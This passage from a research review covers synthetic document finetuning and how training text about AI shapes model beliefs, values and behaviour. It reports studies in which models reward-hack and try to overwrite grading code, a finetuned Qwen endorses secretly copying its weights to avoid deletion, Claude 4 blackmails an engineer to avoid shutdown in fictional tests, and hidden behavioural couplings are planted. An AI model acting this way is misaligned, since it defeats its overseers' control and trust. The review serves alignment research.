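Berglund and colleagues also tested what happens when sources disagree, which Slocum and colleagues did not. Two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot, and examples elsewhere in the training text showed which outlet was right. When one outlet was right 75 per cent of the time, the model repeated that outlet's description for 92 per cent of the chatbots that had no examples. A source's name can therefore affect what a model learns if the name helps predict other text. They tested only whether the model recalled the more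 reliable outlet's description, not whether the model followed it.

### Combining facts without writing out the steps

Owain Evans, who worked on the Pangolin experiment, uses a stricter definition in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), where the reasoning must not appear in the prompt or in the model's output. For example, a model might be asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If it immediately answers "Camilo José Cela", it has presumably worked out the year, 1989, without writing it down.

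Recent models are much better than older ones at combining facts learned in pretraining without writing out the steps. Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* found that GPT-4 answered 9.7 per cent of two-step questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of them and 34 per cent of three-step questions. Gemini did best when a count from 1 to 300 followed the question, which allowed more computation but added no useful information. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning directly, so there is a small chance that some of its answers relied on written steps that the service did not return.

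Smaller models still do poorly on questions that require an unwritten intermediate step. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gives three people's birth years, says which of them each of three other people shares a birth year with, and asks when someone in the second group was born. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50 per cent at best, while guessing would score 33. Every model scored at least 99 per cent when a question needed only one step. All the facts were in the prompt, so the difficulty must have been the unwritten step.

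Facts that researchers implant by finetuning are also harder to combine. According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including GPT-4o failed to combine two implanted facts but could combine an implanted fact with one learned before finetuning. Magnesium would therefore be a relatively easy case for the imagined phlogiston model. The model would need the principle from its old textbooks that burning metals lose phlogiston, but it would already have learned that magnesium is a metal. To predict that charcoal restores a calx, it would have to combine two textbook claims, that charcoal is rich in phlogiston and that a calx lacks it. A model that can write out its reasoning could take these steps one at a time.

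In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested the reverse inference, from behaviour to name. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three chatbots and then showed it a conversation in the style of one of them. The model could identify Pangolin, which answers in German, but struggled to identify a chatbot that always gives the wrong yes-or-no answer and another that uses words beginning with vowels. Success with one description is therefore weak evidence that a model can use the others.

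### Two invented accounts of Claude

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic examined whether descriptions of an AI system could change a model's behavior. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of synthetic documents about Claude, one describing it as exploiting flaws in its reward whenever it can and the other as never doing so. Neither set contained demonstrations of the behavior.

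The first set had 149.9 million tokens and the second 92.3 million, but the difference probably mattered little, because most of the change in behaviour occurred within the first 59 million tokens. The researchers used a Claude Haiku base model and several experimental models of different sizes, the largest called XL. They trained separate copies of each model on the two sets, going through the documents three times.

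The main test used office-like tasks that gave the model an incentive to cheat, such as writing a social media strategy that would be scored only on its predicted engagement. The prompt included honest examples and a statement that nobody overseeing the model would see its written reasoning. Another language model judged whether each answer exploited the reward and whether the reasoning mentioned maximizing reward.

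| Model and measure | Before document training | After "Claude exploits its reward" | After "Claude never does" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, exploited the reward | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku, exploited the reward | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| XL, reasoned about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reasoned about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

In these two models, behaviour changed in the direction the documents described. Both sets discussed reward hacking at length, so exposure to the topic alone cannot explain why one set increased it and the other reduced it. But the first set did not increase exploitation in a model called L, and the second did not reduce it in the smallest model, which often wrote irrelevant answers. Some criteria were also loose, and one counted pretentious language as exploitation, so the totals probably include some innocent answers.

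The second set of documents made the XL model exploit its reward less but reason about reward more. Hu and colleagues attribute this to documents stating that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward. The model seems to have picked up both the interest in reward and the claim that honest work earns it.

The researchers then gave the Haiku models light reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of their answers. The model trained on the first set was also more deceptive and more likely to give political answers that matched the user's views. In a programming test, it tried to overwrite the grading code in 0.09 per cent of cases, compared with 0.02 per cent for the model without document training and 0.01 per cent for the model trained on the second set.

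More realistic training removed most of the serious effects. Hu and colleagues tried supervised training on example conversations and reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Both cut attempts to overwrite the grading code to zero or nearly zero. The increase in deception also disappeared, except that after one version of the reinforcement learning, deceptive reasoning remained at 1.5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

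Some of the subtler effects remained. Models trained on the first set still exploited their reward slightly more often, although some of these differences could be due to chance. The second set still reduced exploitation after reinforcement learning, but not after supervised training. Reinforcement learning may have preserved more because it trains a model on its own answers. A company would normally use both methods in sequence, which would probably remove more of the effects.

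### Descriptions that affect later training

A description may have no visible effect on a model's behaviour but still influence what it learns later. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues first used supervised training, which left their models reasoning little about reward. They then rewarded the models for exploiting flaws. All the models began exploiting flaws more often, but those trained on documents about Claude exploiting its reward reasoned about reward much more than the others.

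Berglund and colleagues found a clearer effect with Pangolin. They rewarded a small model for writing positive film reviews, but gave about ten times as much reward for writing in German, although the prompt never mentioned German. Models trained on descriptions of Pangolin wrote 88 per cent of their answers in German after 500 training steps. Models trained without those descriptions never learned to get the larger reward.

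Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, showed how this effect can cause harm. They trained two models on documents about invented characters, including Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Training on these documents did not make the models discourage friendships. They then trained the models on 1,000 examples that showed only the duck style, and the models began urging users to let friendships fade.

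Across three characters and both models, the second behaviour appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of answers. It never appeared in models trained on the first behaviour but not on the documents. It appeared in at most 10 per cent of answers when the researchers trained a model on a similar behaviour that the documents had not described, such as explaining science like a teacher. Even without further training, the model discouraged friendships in 45 per cent of answers when told to talk like a rubber duck. A developer who tested the model only in its ordinary voice would have missed the problem.

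### A model taught that some AI systems are persons

An independent researcher used SDF to teach Qwen3-32B that some AI systems count as moral persons, meaning their interests matter morally in their own right. In the invented story, a research consortium reaches this conclusion in 2027 about 11 of the 14 advanced systems it assessed. All of them are "long-horizon" agents, which work for long periods and keep memories. The researcher trained the model three times on 6,903 documents of about 1,000 tokens each, without adding ordinary web text.

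The finetuned model scored about as well on Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief depth as models usually do with plausible false claims. Its behaviour varied much more with the situation. The researcher asked 50 questions about an AI that had stolen from its user and claimed the money as payment for degrading work. The original model almost never sided with the AI, while the finetuned model did in 38 per cent of its answers. Stating the claim in the original model's prompt had an even larger effect.

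The researcher then had Claude Sonnet 5 talk with the original and finetuned models in seven scenarios, usually five times per scenario, for up to 30 turns each time. In the AI welfare scenario, the finetuned model called itself a moral person and endorsed secretly copying its parameters to another server to avoid deletion. But it considered it illegitimate to disable a shutdown mechanism. A second model judged these conversations much more concerning than the original model's, partly because the finetuned model kept insisting that the invented consortium existed.

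The two models behaved much alike in five workplace scenarios, even though these involved conflicts between people and AI systems. In one, the model was asked to delete a long-running AI that had expressed a wish to continue existing. In another, it had to choose whether to give a scarce resource to a human or to an AI with a similar need. In the remaining scenario, the finetuned model often made up the results of actions it had not taken, so the comparison was uninformative about AI welfare.

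The setting may have mattered because the workplace scenarios lacked a cue that triggered the claim. In a separate conversation, a user asked whether it was acceptable to delete an annoying language model, and the finetuned model gave an ordinary answer. When the user added that the annoying model was a "long-horizon agent", the finetuned model's response referred to the 2027 assessment and included the argument that deletion might resemble ending a person's life. Adding "long-horizon" to the workplace scenarios would test this explanation.

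The lack of change has other possible explanations. The model might have recalled the claim, but its earlier training against deception and unauthorized action might have had more influence on its behavior. The claim also concerned particular systems in 2027, so ignoring it in a scenario set in the present would be correct. With only about five conversations per scenario, a modest change would also have been easy to miss.

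The model applied the claim too widely in one respect. The story did not say that Qwen was among the systems that qualified, but the model acted as if it was, without good evidence. Berglund and colleagues illustrate the inference this required with an imagined Brad Pitt who has lost his memory. If he reads that Brad Pitt needs daily medicine, he has no reason to take any until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt.

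The experiment cannot show whether the model's values changed. The model's concern for moral persons may have stayed the same while it started to count AI systems among them. In that case, a descriptive claim changed its behavior by extending an existing value to new cases.

### Copying a character or reasoning from a fact

Training on the duck style may have led the models that read about Ducky to adopt the character, including its habit of discouraging friendships. This explanation is simpler and more likely than the models having reasoned from a fact. The models that read about Claude may likewise have copied the assistant in the documents, or they may have reasoned that exploiting flaws earns reward and then done it. The results fit both explanations because the documents describe the same behaviour that the researchers measured.

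*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a general theory that makes imitation plausible. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, documents about AI systems can change what the assistant is like without giving it new reasons to act. Sturgeon and colleagues found, with historical characters, that a model can also adopt a character while holding that character's opinions only weakly.

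Some of the best evidence for imitation comes from *Story Imprinting* (2026), which finetuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people who give advice. The advice is helpful in all but 100 stories, in which the adviser is insulted and then gives subtly harmful advice. After training, the model gave subtly harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9 per cent of the time.

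The assistant also copied helpful characters more readily than dismissive ones. If the helpful characters talked about bees when told not to do something, and the dismissive ones talked about crows, the assistant was more likely to talk about bees. No fact in the stories makes bees a sensible response, so this effect must come from resemblance to the characters.

Imitation could also explain much of the moral-personhood result. The story described AI systems that have continuous selves and pursue their own goals, and the finetuned Qwen attributed similar goals to itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that finetuning on self-descriptions without any stated preferences or goals still made some models more likely to reject changes to themselves and approve of copying themselves. The models may have inferred these preferences from the self-descriptions. But pretraining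 text contains many fictional machines that want to survive, so the self-descriptions may have led the models to imitate one of those.

Researchers can separate the two explanations only with documents for which copying and reasoning predict different behavior, such as documents that describe the people a model deals with instead of the model itself. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) did this with four sets of documents based on the same 1,625 situations. One set portrayed most users of AI chatbots as exploiting others, and another portrayed them as helping others. A model that copied the exploitative users should become exploitative, while one that reasoned from the description should become wary of users.

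The Qwen3-32B models finetuned on the exploitative set did become wary. They attributed bad intentions to 78 per cent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 per cent for the other models. They also played a game in which they could send part of $10 to another player, who received three times the amount and could return some of it. After seeing a record of ten exchanges in which a person had returned little, they sent an average of $0.08. When a random device with the same record controlled the returns, they sent $7.19, a difference that greed alone would not explain.

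Other results look more like imitation. The same training raised the models' scores for manipulative and callous personality traits. When Kumar and colleagues put one of these models in a group of five that shared a limited resource, it planned to mislead the others in every run, and every group exhausted the resource. A model that predicts exploitation might deceive others to protect itself, but it might also be imitating the people described in its training documents.

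The game also produced a result that expected returns do not explain. When an AI user had a good record, models trained on the two sets predicted almost the same return, about $15 if they sent the full $10. But those trained on the exploitative set sent $3.70, while the others sent about $8.60. Distrust evidently affected how much they sent in some way that their forecasts did not capture.

A more direct test would keep the character the same and change one fact about the world. Two sets of documents could both describe Claude as exploiting flaws in its reward, with one set adding that this always succeeds and the other that graders always detect it and give no reward. If the model copied the character, it would exploit flaws about equally often after training on either set, but if it reasoned from the facts to obtain more reward, it would exploit them less often after the second.

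## Corpora written or chosen to shape a model's worldview and values

Kumar and colleagues changed how a model treated people by changing how its training documents described them. Some developers hope to give models good values in a similar way. The hope extends what researchers have learned about false claims to values, and the argument has four premises:

1. A model absorbs what its training text consistently presents as true.
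2. It applies what it has absorbed to related cases that the text never mentions.
3. What it has absorbed survives challenge and further training.
4. Values behave like factual beliefs in these respects.

If all of this were true, a developer could write a large, consistent body of text about an admirable AI and expect the model to become one. SDF experiments support the premises about absorption, spread and survival for plausible factual claims, though implausible claims are much easier to dislodge. Whether the premises also hold for values has to be tested separately.

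### Text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

An AI system is *aligned* if it pursues the goals its developers intended, and *misaligned* if it pursues others, for example by deceiving people or resisting shutdown. The web contains much writing about misaligned AI, from science fiction to safety research. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such text affects how a model behaves when told it is an AI assistant.

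The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed documents that mentioned AI or menacing machines such as HAL 9000, about 9 per cent of the pretraining text, and replaced them with other documents. The remaining two were trained on the ordinary text plus an extra 1 per cent of synthetic documents, about misaligned AI in one case and aligned AI in the other.

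The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, a model designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the current model's values. For 2,671 of the questions, language models wrote thousands of research papers, news articles and film plots in which an AI faces a similar choice. Tice and colleagues deliberately created no documents about the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks.

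| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45 to 9 per cent partly reflects how closely the documents matched the questions. The fall from 40 to 6 per cent is better evidence that the model learned something general, although Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format.

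Adding favourable text about AI worked better than filtering out text about AI. Tice and colleagues point out that their favourable documents often show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, while the model trained on filtered text had read almost nothing about such decisions.

The documents about misaligned AI had much less effect, and none on the held-back questions. Since the two synthetic corpora were the same size and equally one-sided, this is some evidence against the premise that models absorb whatever their text consistently presents. Resistance from prior knowledge would predict the opposite result. If the web mostly portrays AI as dangerous, the favourable documents should have had less effect because they contradicted more of what the model had already learned.

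The favourable documents lowered average scores on seven standard tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Some individual scores fell further. When the documents were present throughout training, the score for everyday physical reasoning fell from 66 to 55 per cent. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per condition, so they cannot tell how much of the decline was due to chance.

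### Documents about Claude's constitution

Anthropic has written a constitution that sets out how its Claude models should think, behave and weigh different goals. According to its January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the company uses the text at several stages of training, and Claude generates training data from it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes some of this work from inside the company. Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. In one, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which it can use to blackmail the engineer. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model by SDF on documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave admirably, and then on a small set of ordinary conversations. With a large corpus that emphasized the stories, the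 blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

Many of the stories depicted difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail or similar temptations. The model therefore applied something it had learned to a situation quite unlike its training text. It is less clear what it had learned. Kutasov and colleagues wrote many of the stories to show psychological skills such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism, but they acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked as well.

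Explanations seem to matter more than examples of good conduct alone. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues finetuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declines temptations very similar to those in the test. Misaligned behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A far smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. A value taught with reasons resembles a framework more than an isolated rule does, because the reasons also apply to cases the rule does not cover.

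### How far a value spreads

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose to study compassion towards animals because developers' usual training seldom addresses it. They finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,700 synthetic documents, such as policy memos and research abstracts. The documents present concern for animal welfare as something that successful institutions and helpful AI systems naturally have.

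Their test has 26 questions. In one, a farmer wants to plan how to spray 1,200 acres of corn and does not mention animals. A language model judges each answer on points such as whether it points out harm to animals and suggests a cheap way to reduce it. The model trained on documents scored 76.8 per cent, compared with 40.4 per cent for a model trained on a similar number of compassionate questions and answers.

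That comparison favours the documents, which supplied 5.12 million tokens of relevant training text, compared with 0.19 million for the answers. The grading may have favoured them too. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the test, and when two other models wrote documents from the same templates, scores were 8 to 9 points lower. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini writes better training data, but a judge that gives higher scores to answers resembling its own writing would produce the same pattern.

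The transfer tests used a better control, a model trained on documents about urban density produced by the same process. Training on the animal documents also raised compassion towards humans, and this difference remained after some ordinary finetuning. The test of animal compassion itself includes an invented deep-sea creature called the Klyr, but concern for the Klyr requires little generalization because the document template already referred to empathy for "non-human entities" in general. The model still gave the right answers about things that nobody regards as sentient, so its compassion did not extend to everything.

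Finetuning a model on politically slanted answers about one subject can shift its views on others. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* finetuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers in dry academic prose, and reports that the models' views shifted in the matching direction on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Putting five of the training examples in the prompt reproduced most of the shift on economics but much less of the shift on the other topics.

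The models' choices between literal left and right also shifted. When choosing between left and right at a fork in the road, or between port and starboard, the right-leaning models picked the right-hand option about 54 per cent of the time and the left-leaning models about 41 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for the original model.

No economic theory implies that one should turn right at a fork, so this is leakage. The shift on criminal justice is harder to classify, because support for free markets does not imply any particular view on prison sentences. The two go together mainly because the same people often hold both, and a model that has learned this pattern can predict one view from the other without any principle that connects them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues offer a possible mechanism in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language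 Models*. They find that some neurons affect a model's stance on many political topics at once, while others are tied to a single topic.

These associations can be hard to predict. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer sports teams from the American coasts and another to prefer teams from the South, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political views moved well away from the original model's, but usually in similar ways and with no clear liberal or conservative lean.

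*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that finetuning on conversations with liberal or conservative content shifted answers most on direct political questions, and less as questions moved from politics towards a general view of the world. The training still affected a practical task that measured gender bias, so a developer who saw the shift fade across a series of questions might wrongly conclude that it could not affect the model's work.

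Rules that a company writes down in advance allow a stricter test, because anyone can check whether the model follows each one. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to ships' crews. A seven-clause Charter sets the rules for sharing out the work, such as favouring qualified crews with the fewest voyages that year. The Charter never mentions cost. The researchers trained models on documents about the Charter, then on worked assignments that depended on only five of its clauses.

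The models followed those five clauses almost perfectly, but so did models that had never read about the Charter, because the assignments alone were enough to teach the clauses. On the two remaining clauses, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller model. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced examples of clerks applying these two clauses with general descriptions of clerks who respect them. Much of the apparent spread of a principle to new cases may therefore depend on examples of those cases in the text.

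### What later training removes

Companies train language models further after pretraining, so a value learned there is useful only if it survives the later training. Tice and colleagues trained all four of their models on about two million conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. After this training, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the one pretrained on ordinary web text. Adding the documents only in the final 1 per cent of pretraining, with about a tenth as much synthetic text, worked almost as well as including them from the beginning.

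Oddly, the model trained on text about misaligned AI also ended up choosing misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports the same result in a larger experiment. Researchers trained copies of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about either aligned or misaligned AI. They then trained the copies to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

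On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies still differed in the expected direction, though by less. In more realistic conversations, the two usually behaved about equally well, and at least as well as a copy trained on neither set. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on misaligned AI did better. On agentic tasks, such as coding tasks that were impossible without cheating, the models' average scores did not differ significantly.

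OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment a more prominent topic for the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. If so, the subject of the text matters more than what the text says about it. That would be a serious problem for anyone who hopes to teach values by describing them, because the model would have learned the topic but not the value.

The compassion results were also fragile. After finetuning on 2,500 ordinary conversations, the model trained on animal documents scored 47.9 per cent and the one trained on compassionate answers scored 41.7 per cent. After 5,000, the scores were 52.2 and 51.7 per cent, and the difference was no longer significant. Both scores rose even though the conversations were unrelated to animals, so the test must partly measure skill at answering questions.

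Baines and colleagues show that a small amount of contrary training can greatly reduce how often a model follows the values it was taught. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about the Charter, then on 8,192 assignments in which the crew favoured by the Charter was also the cheapest. When the Charter favoured a more expensive crew, the model chose that crew 90 per cent of the time. They then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the clerk picked the cheapest crew even though the Charter favoured another. This reduced the rate to 13 per cent.

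The 164 demonstrations of the exact choice in the test are arguably stronger evidence about the task than any number of essays, since only they distinguished between the two motives and showed how a clerk should choose. But real training data probably contains many such accidental demonstrations, and a developer who uses documents to settle what other examples leave ambiguous needs the documents' effect to survive a few of them.

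Kutasov and colleagues report the best evidence that the effects of such documents survive later training. They applied reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour to versions of a small Claude model trained with and without the constitution documents. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage throughout. This reinforcement learning rewarded much the same conduct as the documents described. OpenAI's rewarded correct mathematics and code, and some of Baines and colleagues' examples contradicted the Charter. The documents may help most when later training encourages the same conduct, but the experiments also differ in their models, documents and tests, so this is only one possible explanation.

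Baines and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cho and colleagues in which training on constitutional documents had weaker effects when models had to resist active pressure. That test comes closer than anything described above to arguing with a model about whether an implanted claim is true.

### Where values differ from facts

The premise that values behave like factual beliefs is the weakest of the four. The weight of a calx counted against phlogiston theory, but no measurement can refute the view that clerks should share work fairly. In the invented world, the Charter's choice cost on average about 50 per cent more than the cheapest crew, but someone who values fairness can accept that figure and still be willing to pay the extra.

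This might make values easier to implant than false theories. The inverse-cube law contradicted everything a model had read about the inverse-square law. A value may not contradict any fact the model has already learned. For example, nothing in GLM's pretraining contradicted the Charter of an imaginary sea.

But a value that contradicts nothing may also have nothing to support it. If a few documents placed Paris in Italy, a model would still have thousands of other facts that imply it is in France. Hardly anything outside the training documents supports the Charter, which may be why so few examples could overturn it. One could test this by implanting an equally isolated fact about the same world and seeing whether 164 contrary examples overturned it as easily.

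Real values are seldom this isolated, because people usually defend them partly with facts. The animal documents deliberately avoided moral instructions and instead claimed that attention to welfare leads to greater efficiency and better results, which evidence can refute. A model that cared about animals only because doing so was efficient would have no reason to continue once it learned that cruelty was more efficient.

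A model can also describe a value correctly without acting on it. After the 164 contrary examples, GLM still described the Charter correctly and claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit. A different model, trained by reinforcement learning, sometimes quoted the Charter word for word in its reasoning but then chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

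Kutasov and colleagues looked for a similar gap. They found that models that could recall more of the constitution also blackmailed less, and they take this as a sign that the models had partly internalized it. But larger corpora improved both scores, so the correlation does not show that knowing the text caused the better behaviour. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", and the difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a production model. These models have learned facts about a character called Claude without fully applying them to themselves.

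*Propositional alignment* asks whether a model trained to believe that it dislikes lying would actually dislike it. The post argues that people usually believe they want something because they already want it. People can also come to want something by persuading themselves for long enough that they do, but this effect is slower and weaker, and training on documents would have to rely on it.

The workshop paper on political conversations also tested whether facts alone can change values. It trained models by SDF on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and the overdiagnosis of disease. The models' sentiment changed on questions directly about these subjects, but not on loosely related ones, and their behaviour in practical tasks did not change. Conversations in which someone stated political preferences had affected behaviour more readily.

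Brazilek and Tidmarsh's result seems to conflict with this, because their documents also presented factual claims and did change the advice that models gave. One difference is that their documents described AI assistants as compassionate. Documents that linked compassion to AI had a noticeably larger effect than documents that discussed animal welfare without mentioning AI. A description of AI assistants gives a model a character to imitate, whereas the model can infer little about how to act from a fact about farms. If imitation explains most of the effect, experiments on false laws of nature are a poor guide to the effects of documents like these.

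### Selected truths, open norms and deliberate falsehoods

A corpus can shape a model without containing any false statements. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* includes a set of 50 marketing answers about dietary supplements. Every claim in them had research behind it and every dose was within the studied range, but the answers emphasized whatever favoured the product. After training on them, GPT-4.1 pushed back less against users' dangerous delusions, and its score fell from 0.74 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

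Checking facts would not catch this problem, and aiming for balance may not prevent it. The same researchers wrote a balanced version of their economics answers, which still moved the model to the right. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data removed most of the effect of the right-leaning answers but only about half of the effect of the left-leaning ones.

An openly normative text states how a model should behave, without claiming to describe the world. Claude's constitution is mainly normative. A reader can disagree with the statement "Claude should be honest" but can't expose it as a fabrication.

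The synthetic documents that Anthropic derives from the constitution are less pure. Kutasov and colleagues told the model that wrote them not to invent facts about the outside world and to leave out named experts, dates and links. They said that false details could lead the trained model to make things up. But they let the writing model present documents as blog posts from Anthropic and invent quotations from Claude, as long as the quotations agreed with the constitution. The documents describe Claude as already having the character that the training is meant to produce, so a description may be false when written and become true because a model learned from it.

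The animal documents are plainly false in places. Their template said that research at Berkeley had found that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human entities. One sample memo gives precise figures, such as a 65 per cent reduction in the displacement of foxes in Singapore. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that appeals to trusted institutions made the documents especially effective, whereas source credibility made almost no difference when Slocum and colleagues implanted facts. A model can therefore come to hold a good value because of invented evidence, which it could check if it had access to a search engine.

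### Whether deception would damage trust

*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a post from June 2026, argues that capable models will eventually notice synthetic documents in their training data, because these describe events and articles that nothing else in the corpus mentions and because language models are good at recognizing machine-written text. A model that worked this out might then identify with the familiar story in which parents raise a child on a false picture of the world and the child discovers the truth and rebels. The post recommends honest training data, and cites Claude's constitution as an example because it doesn't try to change what Claude believes about the world.

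The author calls the argument speculative, and the replies identify several gaps. A model understands little about its own situation during pretraining on the documents, so it would have to recall them in detail later. By then it would have learned from synthetic text written for many other purposes, and might see nothing sinister in these documents. One reply adds that a model given no good character to begin with might be more likely to resent its later training.

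Experiments on facts do not settle this question. Slocum and colleagues found that Llama learned false claims even from documents it could recognize as machine-written, but they used only 20 million tokens per claim, whereas Tice and colleagues generated about 11 billion. A model might also learn to discount synthetic documents if the rest of its corpus kept contradicting them, much as Berglund and colleagues' model learned to favour the more reliable news outlet.

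Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, had raised a similar objection when Wang and colleagues introduced SDF in 2025. Kulveit expected the practice to make relations between models and developers adversarial. He compared an implanted belief to the propaganda that Soviet party members repeated on the right occasions without necessarily believing it. By that comparison, a model would compartmentalize the falsehood, keeping it separate from its other beliefs.

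Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind SDF, agreed that this was a concern for widely released models, but said developers could prevent most of the harm by telling a model that they had used the technique, without listing the false claims. Marks compared this to a virology professor who announces on the first day that the course contains some deliberate errors, meant to hinder anyone who wants to build a weapon. Students would probably not feel betrayed, and would still trust the professor on other subjects.

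Kulveit still worried that telling a model that even its finetuning data contains lies could lead it to doubt everything it learns from finetuning, including its values. Web text and users' messages are full of errors that nobody can prevent, but finetuning is the closest a developer comes to instructing a model directly.

Disclosure does little harm when the text consists of stories or norms, because the explanation doesn't undermine them. Several people in the later discussion, including the person who gave the warning, favoured telling models that such stories are synthetic and what they are for. The notices on Slocum and colleagues' documents only slightly weakened the training for most claims, but the researchers did not measure whether the notices affected how much the model trusted its developers.

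Marks also wanted to treat research models differently from released ones, because experimenters already tell research models many false things during tests. But a released model may suspect that it is being tested, and Marks conceded that lies told to research models could therefore make released models less willing to believe their developers.
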